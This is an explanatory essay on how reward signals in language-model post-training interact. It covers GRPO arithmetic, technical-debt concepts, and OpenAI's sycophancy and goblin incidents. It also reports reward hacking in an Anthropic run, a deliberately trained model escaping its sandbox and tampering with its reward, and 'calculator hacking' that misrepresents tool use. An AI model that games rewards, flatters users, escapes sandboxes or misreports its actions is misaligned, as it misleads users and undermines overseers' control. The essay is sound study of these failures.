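# Applying production machine learning checks to the reward signals used in language model post-training

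## What a reward stack is and what production machine learning teams check

Developers train a large language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. In post-training, developers turn it into a usable assistant, first by fine-tuning it on examples of good responses and then by reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, other programs or models give them a score called the reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes ChatGPT's training in similar terms.

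Developers usually want several things from a response. OpenAI names correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published guidelines for model behaviour, and whether users like the answer. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) adds style, consistency and the length of the reasoning or the answer. Each of these can become a reward signal, which is one scored component of the reward. The reward stack of a post-training run is all of its reward signals, together with the models, code, prompts and weights that produce and combine them.

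### One prompt through one training step

The policy is the model being trained. Suppose a prompt asks it for the average speed of a train that covers 240 kilometres in three hours, with an explanation and the final answer in a box. The policy samples a group of responses, called rollouts, to this prompt. This example uses four. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's technical report on its reasoning model, reports 16 per question, and the company's earlier *DeepSeekMath* (2024) reports 64.

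Three graders then score every rollout. One program takes the last number in the response, compares it with 80 and returns 1 or 0. A second language model reads the explanation and rates its clarity between 0 and 1. Another short program returns 1 if the answer stands in a box and 0 if it does not. The training code multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

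*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes this weighted sum as common practice. In the example, the weights are 1 for correctness, 0.5 for clarity and 0.2 for format.

The total alone does not tell the optimiser what to do, since a total of 1.2 may be good for a hard prompt and poor for an easy one. The optimiser needs an advantage, a measure of how much better a rollout scored than some baseline. Older methods train a second large model to estimate the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without that model and uses the other rollouts for the same prompt:

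Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The four totals below have a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of about 0.52.

| Rollout | Correct | Clarity | Format | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.6 | +1.35 |
| B | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.2 | +0.58 |
| C | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | −0.96 |
| D | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.96 |

In the last part of the step, the optimiser changes the policy. In the basic form of GRPO, every token (a word or a piece of one) in a rollout is assigned that rollout's advantage. The update makes the tokens of A and B more probable and those of C and D less probable, in proportion to the advantages. To keep the change small, clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability beyond a set range in one update, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference copy of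 the model. The next step draws its rollouts from the changed policy.

A rollout's advantage depends on the other rollouts in its group, so it can change even when the rollout doesn't. If D had reached the right answer, B's advantage would have dropped from 0.58 to 0.11. A signal that gives every rollout in the group the same score has no influence, because subtracting the mean removes it. C and D receive the same advantage although they failed in different ways, so the update discourages D's clear explanation as strongly as C's muddled one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages on prompts where nearly all rollouts are right or nearly all are wrong. Some variants leave this division out, and *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) distinguishes the three methods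 in its title by how they handle the standard deviation.

### Kinds of grader

A grader is anything that produces a reward signal. The simplest kind is a verifier, a program that checks a response. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a rule that compares the final answer to a math problem with a known result, and test cases that submitted code has to pass. A verifier can also return values other than 0 and 1. The same stack includes a language-consistency reward, the proportion of words in the model's reasoning that are in the target language. DeepSeek added this reward because the model mixed languages, and kept it even though its own tests showed a slight loss of performance.

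Many qualities have no such test. For these, a developer can train a reward model, which learns from preference data to score responses. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, supplied the preferences by comparing each pair four times, with the order of the two responses randomised. DeepSeek averaged the four judgments and kept only pairs with a clear difference. It trained a separate safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe". The helpfulness model scores only the final summary that the user would read, while the safety model also scores the reasoning.

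An LLM judge is a language model that a developer prompts, rather than trains, to score a response, often against written criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual scheme. Each prompt has its own list of weighted criteria, the judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and a formula combines the marks into one number. The number rises when a response meets a criterion with a positive weight or avoids one with a negative weight. Judges can also rank responses. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) arranges 16 rollouts in a ring and has the judge compare each only with its neighbours. This takes 16 calls, instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Each rollout appears once in first position and once in second, which cancels any preference the judge has for one position.

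OpenAI has also used user feedback, in the form of thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT, as a reward signal. Users do not see the rollouts in a training batch, so a model presumably predicts how they would vote, though OpenAI's post does not describe the mechanism.

Published stacks mix these kinds. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a model to predict how a software environment will respond to an agent's actions, combines a judge and a verifier. The judge scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, and the code rescales the average to a range of 5 to 25. The verifier's 0 or 1 becomes 0 or 25, and the two scores are combined at a ratio of nine to one in favour of the judge. If these are weights, passing the verifier's strict check adds slightly less reward than three one-point improvements on the judge's rubric. When the judge fails to return a valid score, the reward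 defaults to 0, which is lower than the worst score the judge can give.

In *DeepSeek-R1*, the graders depend on the prompt. Reasoning prompts get accuracy and format rules, weighted equally. Each general prompt belongs to either the helpfulness set or the safety set and gets a reward model and a format reward. No rollout therefore receives both a helpfulness score and a safety score, so those two signals can affect each other only through the parameters of the policy they both train. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them open to reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure. In the second reinforcement learning stage, it used the preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

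### Technical debt in machine learning systems

Engineers who run machine learning in live products dealt with complicated combinations of signals well before language models had reward stacks. The standard account of their problems is *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google. Technical debt is a software engineering metaphor for the extra work that quick solutions create later. The paper argues that machine learning systems collect an additional kind of technical debt, which is hard to find because it is in the connections between components rather than in the code of any one of them.

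Their first concept is entanglement. A model mixes its input features, so a change in the distribution of one feature can change the weights the model gives to all the others. They call this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and extend it to learning settings, sampling methods and data selection. A reward stack behaves the same way even before any learning. If the developer removes the format reward from the train example, all four advantages change. B's rises from 0.58 to 0.78 although its correctness and clarity scores stay the same, and C and D no longer tie.

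Sculley and colleagues warn that, because of entanglement, improving one model in an ensemble can make the whole ensemble less accurate. An ensemble works well when its members make different mistakes, and the improved model's remaining mistakes may coincide more with those of the others. The same could happen when a developer averages the scores of two judges. Improving the second judge helps little if it now shares the first one's bias toward long answers.

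A related problem is the correction cascade, in which a team fixes the output of one model by building another on top of it. The second model depends on the first, so improving either one can make the combined result worse. For example, a developer might add a length penalty because the reward model favours long answers. If the developer later retrains the reward model to remove that bias but keeps the penalty, the policy will learn to write answers that are too short.

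Undeclared consumers are systems that use a model's output without the knowledge of the team that maintains the model. The output sits in a log or a shared file, and engineers under deadline pressure take whatever signal is convenient. In a laboratory, one team might filter its fine-tuning data with another team's reward model. A change to the reward would then also change the filtered dataset, which nobody would have thought to check.

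Data dependencies are inputs that another system produces. Compilers can trace dependencies between pieces of code, but equivalent tools for data are much rarer. Unstable data dependencies, which can change over time, do the most harm. Even correcting a systematic error in an input can make a model's output worse, because the model has probably adjusted to the error and the correction may come without notice. The usual remedy is to freeze a version of the input until someone has vetted the new one, which means working with stale data in the meantime. An LLM judge behind a commercial interface is an unstable dependency whenever its provider can replace the underlying model during a training run.

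The last concept is the feedback loop, which can be direct or hidden. In a direct feedback loop, a model influences the selection of its own future training data, as when a recommender learns from clicks on items it chose to display. Sculley and colleagues treat this as a hazard to contain, for instance by adding randomness or shielding some data from the model's influence. In reinforcement learning, the loop is part of the method, since every step trains the policy on text it has just written. In a hidden feedback loop, two systems influence each other through their effects on the world. Sculley and colleagues give the example of a web page where one system picks the products and another picks the reviews, so changing either affects how users click on both. Votes on a released chatbot can create such a loop, because they shape the reward for the next model and depend on what earlier rewards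 trained the current model to say.

These parallels are inexact in one respect, because rewards are the target, while features are inputs to a model whose target is fixed.

### Five practices

Production teams address these problems with routines, five of which have an obvious use for a reward stack. A readiness rubric is a checklist that a team scores before launch. The best-known example, *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017), lists 28 tests and monitoring needs. Data validation means automatically checking incoming data against a written description of the expected data, as TensorFlow (2018) does with a schema that developers either enforce or deliberately update. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) justifies the effort by noting that input errors can cancel any gain from a better algorithm. Dependency tracking means recording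 which data, models and code each component relies on, so that a team can find everything a change will affect. A component ablation removes one part, retrains the system and compares the results. Sculley and colleagues recommend doing this regularly for every input feature to find those that contribute nothing. Live monitoring tracks the running system and raises an alarm, or acts automatically, when the system's behaviour leaves the expected range.

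Engineers developed all five checks mainly for systems that make predictions. A team can apply each one to a single grader with little adaptation, for example by validating its inputs, recording its version and monitoring its scores. They may not catch effects that no single reward signal produces alone.

### What counts as an interaction

Sculley and colleagues suggest that a team ask itself whether improving one model or signal degrades others. For two reward signals, A and B, the question has an exact form. Train the same starting model four times: with both signals, with A only, with B only and with neither, leaving the rest of the stack alone. Measure some behaviour Y in each of the four trained models, for example the percentage of responses that endorse a user's false claim. The interaction is

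I = Y(both) − Y(A only) − Y(B only) + Y(neither)

In an invented example, the model endorses the false claim in 4% of cases with neither signal, 5% with only A, 7% with only B and 20% with both. A alone adds one percentage point and B alone adds three, so if the effects were additive, the rate with both signals would be 8%. It is 20%, so the interaction is 12 points. A team that tested each signal separately would have seen only the one-point and three-point increases and might reasonably have approved both.

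The weighted sum does not rule this out, because adding rewards does not mean their effects on the trained policy's behaviour also add.

Interpreting the sign of I requires knowing which direction of Y counts as a larger effect. Suppose A and B each cut the average answer from 500 tokens to 300, and together cut it to 250. Then I is +150 even though the signals hinder each other, since the second removes only 50 tokens when added to the first but would remove 200 alone. Whether there is an interaction also depends on the scale. If a behaviour occurs at a rate of 2% with neither signal, 4% with A, 6% with B and 12% with both, the interaction is four percentage points. But B triples the rate whether or not A is present, so there is no interaction on a ratio scale. A team therefore has to choose Y and its scale before it looks at the results.

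Interactions can arise by at least five routes:

- The arithmetic of the combination can reverse what a signal was meant to do. In *Think Twice* (2026) wrong answers earn 0, correct answers earn 1, and correct answers longer than the median correct one earn 0.5; once more than two thirds of a group is correct, every long correct answer falls below the group's mean and the update discourages it. Correlation matters too: *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that positively correlated rewards strengthen each other's hold on the summed advantage.
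- Signals compete during optimisation. Liu and colleagues found that when one objective is much easier than the rest, the policy often maximises that one whatever the weights, and *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) describes conflicting preferences whose gradients interfere with each other.
- One signal restrains what another encourages, so that weakening the first lets the second take effect. OpenAI believes that this contributed to a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users.
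- Behaviour transfers between training conditions. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a verbal habit to a reward that applied under only one personality setting, and the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate without that setting.
- Developers reuse model outputs as later training data, so that a habit which one reward encouraged in the rollouts can return through fine-tuning or preference data after the reward itself has gone.

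## Two ChatGPT incidents traced to reward signals

OpenAI has published accounts of two cases in which reward signals gave ChatGPT an unintended habit. In April 2025, an update made the chatbot flatter its users. In late 2025, OpenAI's models began putting goblins into their metaphors. The two cases had different causes, and a check that catches one might not catch the other.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

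OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness over the next year. Each update involved new post-training. Teams often tested many small changes to the training process independently, combined them into one model and then evaluated that model for launch.

The update of 25 April 2025 made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic: it tried to please users instead of giving honest advice. OpenAI writes that, besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. One person reported on Reddit that ChatGPT had endorsed a decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), a news report on a later update. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week at the time.

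The update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, better use of memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial individually. The feedback change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes also prefer the more agreeable answer. The company believes that the changes together weakened the influence of a "primary reward signal", which it does not identify and which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and says only that each change "may have played a part". It has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but has no evidence of a broad effect.

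A signal can lose influence in this way even if nobody lowers its weight. Suppose the policy writes one honest and one flattering response to a user's business plan, and the original stack scores the honest one 0.20 higher. A thumbs reward narrows the gap by 0.15, and a second change narrows it by 0.10. If the optimiser is GRPO and the group contains only these two responses, the higher-scoring one gets an advantage of +1 and the other −1, whatever the size of the gap.

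| Changes made to the stack | Honest score minus flattering score | Advantage of the flattering response |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | +0.20 | −1 |
| Thumbs reward only | +0.05 | −1 |
| Second change only | +0.10 | −1 |
| Both | −0.05 | +1 |

Training penalizes flattery exactly as much as before if only one of the changes is made, but rewards it if both are, even though their effects on the score gap just add up. The numbers are invented, OpenAI has not said which algorithm it used, and the shift would be more gradual in larger groups. But the example shows how two changes can look harmless when tested separately and still have a bad effect together.

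### Why the review did not stop the launch

Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations of the combined model on prepared datasets for mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new model and comparing the results with those for the old one. These users seemed to like the update.

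The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes among the metrics for such tests, and the new reward used the same kind of data. A policy that had learned to earn approval could be expected to score well on those votes. OpenAI concluded that the test lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

The only warning came from experienced OpenAI staff, who talk to each new model at length in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some of them said that this model "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of this work had yet produced a required pre-deployment evaluation. A readiness rubric would reveal that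 gap only if it included an item on it. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good metrics against these vague concerns. It launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as the wrong call.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation, which quickly reduced the harm without retraining. On Monday it began a full rollback to the earlier version, which took around 24 hours because a faster switch could have destabilised the service. OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good.

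### Whether the flattery was an interaction

OpenAI describes an interaction but has not published ablations that would confirm it. None of the four sycophancy rates needed for the calculation is public.

OpenAI's statement that each change had looked beneficial individually does not show that the changes caused sycophancy by interacting. If no deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy, the tests of individual changes may not have tracked it either. For example, the model might have endorsed false claims in 4% of cases before the update, 19% with only the thumbs reward, 5% with only the other changes and 20% with everything. The interaction would then be zero, since the separate increases of 15 points and one point add up to the total of 16. The thumbs reward would have caused nearly all of the increase, yet still have looked beneficial in tests that measured only helpfulness and user approval.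 OpenAI's explanation may well be right, and the company has evidence that outsiders lack, but its published facts are compatible with either an interaction or a single harmful signal.

OpenAI also expanded its explanation within days. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and mentions neither a newly added reward signal nor the weakening of another. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), who had called that account "relatively thin", welcomed the second and compared it to a good outage post-mortem, the analysis that engineers write after a service fails.

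### The goblin habit

The second incident developed much more slowly. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began investigating its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the investigators to include them. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not seem alarming, and OpenAI acknowledges that the habit may have started earlier.

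With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a larger increase. This time the company looked at where the words occurred. ChatGPT users could choose among several personalities, including "Nerdy", which had a system prompt with instructions to use playful language and appreciate the world's strangeness. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". They therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions per response as other ChatGPT responses.

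This concentration could have come from the prompt alone, since a model instructed to be playful will use playful words. To find out whether training had contributed, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that did not, and to check how each reward signal had scored them. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score outputs with these words higher, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

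Comparing outputs for the same task keeps differences between tasks from being mistaken for an effect of the word "goblin". Fantasy stories, for example, might both mention goblins more often and earn higher scores. The comparison also resembles the one GRPO makes within a group of outputs, where a reward that scores the goblin version higher than the others pushes the policy toward goblins.

The 76.2% is the share of datasets in which the difference was positive. OpenAI doesn't report the size of the difference or the number of datasets. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the word itself, because responses that mentioned goblins may have been more playful in other ways, and the grader may have been rewarding that playfulness. The creatures became more frequent in either case, but the distinction matters for the fix, because a grader that rewards playfulness in general could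 encourage another tic once the goblins are gone.

### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to rollouts with the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the mentions of creatures came from responses without it. The company therefore tracked mentions during training both with and without the prompt, and found that they grew by nearly the same proportion. The rates themselves could still differ greatly. For example, if the rate rose from 1% to 3% with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.03% without it, it would triple in both conditions but remain a hundred times higher with the prompt.

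Some other part of training could also have caused the parallel growth by encouraging creatures everywhere, but the audit makes this less likely because it pointed to one reward. OpenAI concludes that the evidence overall suggests transfer, meaning that the policy learned the habit under one prompt and carried it over to others, presumably because the same parameters produce all of its responses.

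The tic also spread through reused data. Some of the playful responses that earned high rewards contained the tic, so it became more common in rollouts. OpenAI used model-generated rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made the model even more likely to produce the tic. When the company searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

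OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. It also removed the reward signal from training and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI excluded GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses. In Codex, OpenAI resorted to an instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that the model must never talk about the listed creatures, or any others, unless they are unambiguously relevant to the request.

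This case is evidence of transfer and data reuse that began with a single reward signal. OpenAI does not report that the Nerdy reward had to combine with another signal to produce the habit, so there is no interaction to calculate. The evidence that the reward produced the habit is fairly strong, because OpenAI examined the scores themselves. The evidence on data reuse is weaker. The goblins found in the fine-tuning data show that the habit could have spread this way, but not how much of the increase in GPT-5.5 came from it. OpenAI does not say whether GPT-5.5 also trained on the Nerdy reward before its removal, which would be a simpler explanation. It also does not explain why a reward for nerdiness favoured creatures.

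### A training run that Anthropic rolled back

Anthropic noticed a similar transfer while training its model Claude Mythos Preview with reinforcement learning. In February 2026, the model began to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the habit had generalised from tasks whose prompts did mention one, much as the goblins had spread beyond the Nerdy prompt.

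In the same run, the model also kept piling on disclaimers and caveats to game a reward meant to encourage honesty, which is ordinary reward hacking of one signal. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a saved copy of the model that had not yet learned either habit. It also changed the training environments, the tasks and settings in which the model earns its rewards, to keep the model from relearning the habits. Anthropic gives no rates for either habit, so readers cannot tell how common they had become.

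By spring, Anthropic was producing new environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes for about a month and flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for faults ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. Automated monitors were not enough, because human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives.

Anthropic also ran a causal test, which is missing from OpenAI's two accounts. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked simulated systems and tampered with its own reward function. The same model did not misbehave to the same degree before this training. The comparison supports the claim that rewarding such exploits can cause serious misbehaviour. Because Anthropic used all 80 environments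 together, the comparison can't show which ones mattered or whether any interacted.

### What a developer's own account can establish

Outsiders can confirm part of each ChatGPT incident. Users saw the flattery and the goblins, and the release dates are public. Outsiders can't check the causes, because only OpenAI has the reward scores, the weights and the intermediate models. OpenAI's account of events is more believable because some of it counts against the company's own interest, such as the decision to launch despite its testers' doubts. This adds little support for the causal explanation, because OpenAI could sincerely believe it and still be wrong.

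Several reports together can support a conclusion that none of them states. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, collects Anthropic's own reports of errors that exposed a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, to the signals that train or oversee it. One technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during Mythos's training and also affected two other models. Redwood infers from the repetition that Anthropic's processes were inadequate, whereas a single error could have been bad luck.

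A developer can also publish its forecasts before it sees the outcome. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a method in which OpenAI replays past conversations using a new model and counts the misbehaviour in its replies. The researchers publicly registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before inspecting the data from real use, which made their failures visible. One forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual figure was 35.2. The paper gives readers a prediction and a result to compare, which neither ChatGPT post-mortem does, but it does not trace the behaviour to any reward.

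On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model for ChatGPT's free users, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae reports that the new version made more factual errors than its predecessor on all six of OpenAI's measures, and that its score on a set of health questions fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. These figures don't establish the cause. Training against flattery may have reduced accuracy, but the shorter answers or an unrelated change in the same update could equally be responsible.

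Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors at OpenAI and Anthropic, introduces a framework for measuring more directly which training pressures make a trait more common. Applied to a run like the one behind the GPT-4o update, such a method might show how much each reward contributed. It could not show how often such incidents occur, because the public learns only of those that users notice or developers choose to report. For example, Anthropic dealt with the notes to the reviewer in February and described them in a post at the end of August.

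## Why a reward is not a fixed prediction target

OpenAI tested the sycophantic GPT-4o partly with the same kind of user votes that had helped to train it. A comparable test of a spam filter would be sounder because the filter does not write the emails it sorts, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy writes the responses that the graders score. Many production checks assume that the data do not depend on the model. The formulas for supervised learning and reinforcement learning show where that assumption fails.

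### The two objectives

Supervised learning looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest expected loss:

minimise E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D

Here z is an example, such as an email with its label, ℓ measures the model's error on that example, and E is the average over the distribution D. Reinforcement learning looks for the parameters that give the highest expected reward:

maximise E[r(x, y)], with x drawn from D and y drawn from π_θ(· | x)

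The prompts x still come from a fixed dataset, but the policy π_θ generates the responses y. The formula leaves out the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

In the supervised formula, θ appears only in the loss, whereas in the reinforcement learning formula, if the graders are frozen, it appears only in the distribution. Training can therefore raise the expected reward only by changing which responses the policy writes. Suppose the policy writes responses that score either 0.6 or 0.9. If training raises the share scoring 0.9 from 10% to 90%, the expected reward rises from 0.63 to 0.87, although neither score has changed.

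Reinforcement learning differs from supervised training in where its data come from, since both can use rewards. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, compare two methods that differ only in this way. Both train only on correct responses and weight them equally. The offline method samples its responses once, from the supervised fine-tuned model, which leaves a fixed dataset that a team can validate like any other. The online method samples them from the current policy, so the dataset changes with every update. For the same reason, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating reinforcement learning from human feedback as supervised fine-tuning with a different loss.

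### Three assumptions that fail

Production checks usually assume that a model's inputs come from outside the model. But a grader's input is a prompt with a response, and every update to the policy changes the distribution of responses. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had inadvertently learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Suppose such a model misjudges 5% of ordinary responses and 90% of those with a needless apology. If 1% of the responses in its validation set contain a needless apology, its error rate on that set is about 6%. If the policy then learns to add needless apologies to 60% of its rollouts, the same reward model's error rate on those rollouts is 56%.

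Another assumption is that a score means the same thing throughout training. Suppose a grader's score is the true quality of a response plus independent noise, both normally distributed. When a rollout scores above the average, the share of its lead that reflects true quality is, on average,

variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of noise)

If true quality and reward noise each have a variance of 1, a rollout that scores one point above the mean is, on average, half a point better in true quality. Training may make the rollouts more alike in quality. If the variance of true quality drops to 0.25 and the noise stays the same, a one-point lead corresponds to a true difference of only 0.2 points. GRPO hides this change by dividing by the standard deviation, which rescales the rewards to the same spread in both cases.

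Teams are also wrong to assume that better offline scores imply better behaviour. An offline score is an average over stored responses, so it reflects the policy that wrote them. Suppose the developer could replace the reward model above with one that misjudges 8% of all responses, including apologies. The original has a lower error rate on the validation set, at 6%, but a far higher one on the later rollouts. The replacement would also give the policy less reason to apologise, so training with it would produce different rollouts, and no stored dataset can represent the rollouts from both reward models.

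Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that a grader's most important errors are among the highest-scoring responses, where it has to tell excellent responses from merely great ones. The initial model seldom writes such responses, so a validation set drawn from its outputs will contain few of them. A grader can therefore perform well on average on that set and still fail on the responses that training will favour.

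### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation is training so hard against an imperfect reward that the reward keeps rising while the quality it stands for falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. For each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they labelled the one the gold model scored higher as preferred. They used most of these pairs to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

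They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far the result had moved from the initial policy, they used the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every response the same probability and grows as they differ. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score R followed these curves:

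best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The score starts at zero for the initial policy. The coefficient α sets the early gain, and β sets the later loss. Under the reinforcement learning formula, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times that value of d. The table uses invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.5, and assumes the proxy score grows in proportion to d, which is roughly how the proxies eventually behaved.

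| Distance d | KL divergence | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.31 |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 2.7 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 16 | 4.0 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 36 | 6.0 | 0.62 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 7.4 | 0.00 |

A developer who saw only the proxy score would see steady progress all the way down the table.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more preference data gave better gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A KL divergence penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, but the researchers caution that this may depend on their training settings.

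Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will keep scoring longer answers higher even after extra length has stopped helping. The experiment is limited because it used a gold model in place of people, so the results don't measure any gap between the labels and what people want. Another limit is that it optimized each policy against only one learned reward.

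Later work found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train a policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a revised law that accounts for the amount of preference data. With a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, the revised law explained 97% to 99% of the variance.

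The reward model usually learns from responses by the supervised fine-tuned model, but the policy's responses become less like these during training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) concludes that the standard method may therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited data of this kind. It proposes retraining the reward model in stages on the existing comparisons, giving more weight to those that resemble the current policy's responses. This led to a higher final reward.

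Collecting fresh labels during training should also help. If the coefficients stay the same across rounds and the distances sum, Gao and colleagues' formula implies that training in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd log k to the final gold score. With the coefficients in the table, four rounds would raise the score at d = 4 from 1.23 to 4.00. This is an extrapolation from their curves that they did not test.

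### Overoptimisation with several rewards

With several rewards, the total can rise while the most important one falls. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on math problems with equally weighted rewards for correctness, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40 of one run, the average total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The policy had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers, so the format and length rewards together gained about 0.70, more than the 0.17 lost on correctness.

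Such a shift can sustain itself because it also changes the data for the next update. The researchers used groups of eight rollouts. If every rollout has the same independent chance of being correct, about 9% of groups contain no correct answer at an accuracy of 0.258, and about 47% contain none at 0.090. The correctness reward cancels out of the advantages in those groups, so at the lower accuracy it affects only about half of the prompts, even though its weight has not changed.

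A model's mean score can rise while its accuracy falls. Training Qwen3-4B-Instruct with fixed weights raised the mean of its final test scores for accuracy, format and length from 46.0 to 75.4 out of 100, but lowered its accuracy from 55.9 to 37.5. A method that shifts weight toward lagging rewards reached a mean of 66.8 and an accuracy of 60.7. Ranking the two trained models by mean score would therefore select the less accurate one. The same fixed weights raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base from 8.5 to 15.9, so the harm depends on the model.

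Yuan and colleagues blame the way the rewards are combined, since each of the three is meaningful on its own. That is plausible, but the figures do not establish that the rewards interacted. Responses became much shorter during the run, and a length reward could have cut the reasoning short even without the format reward.

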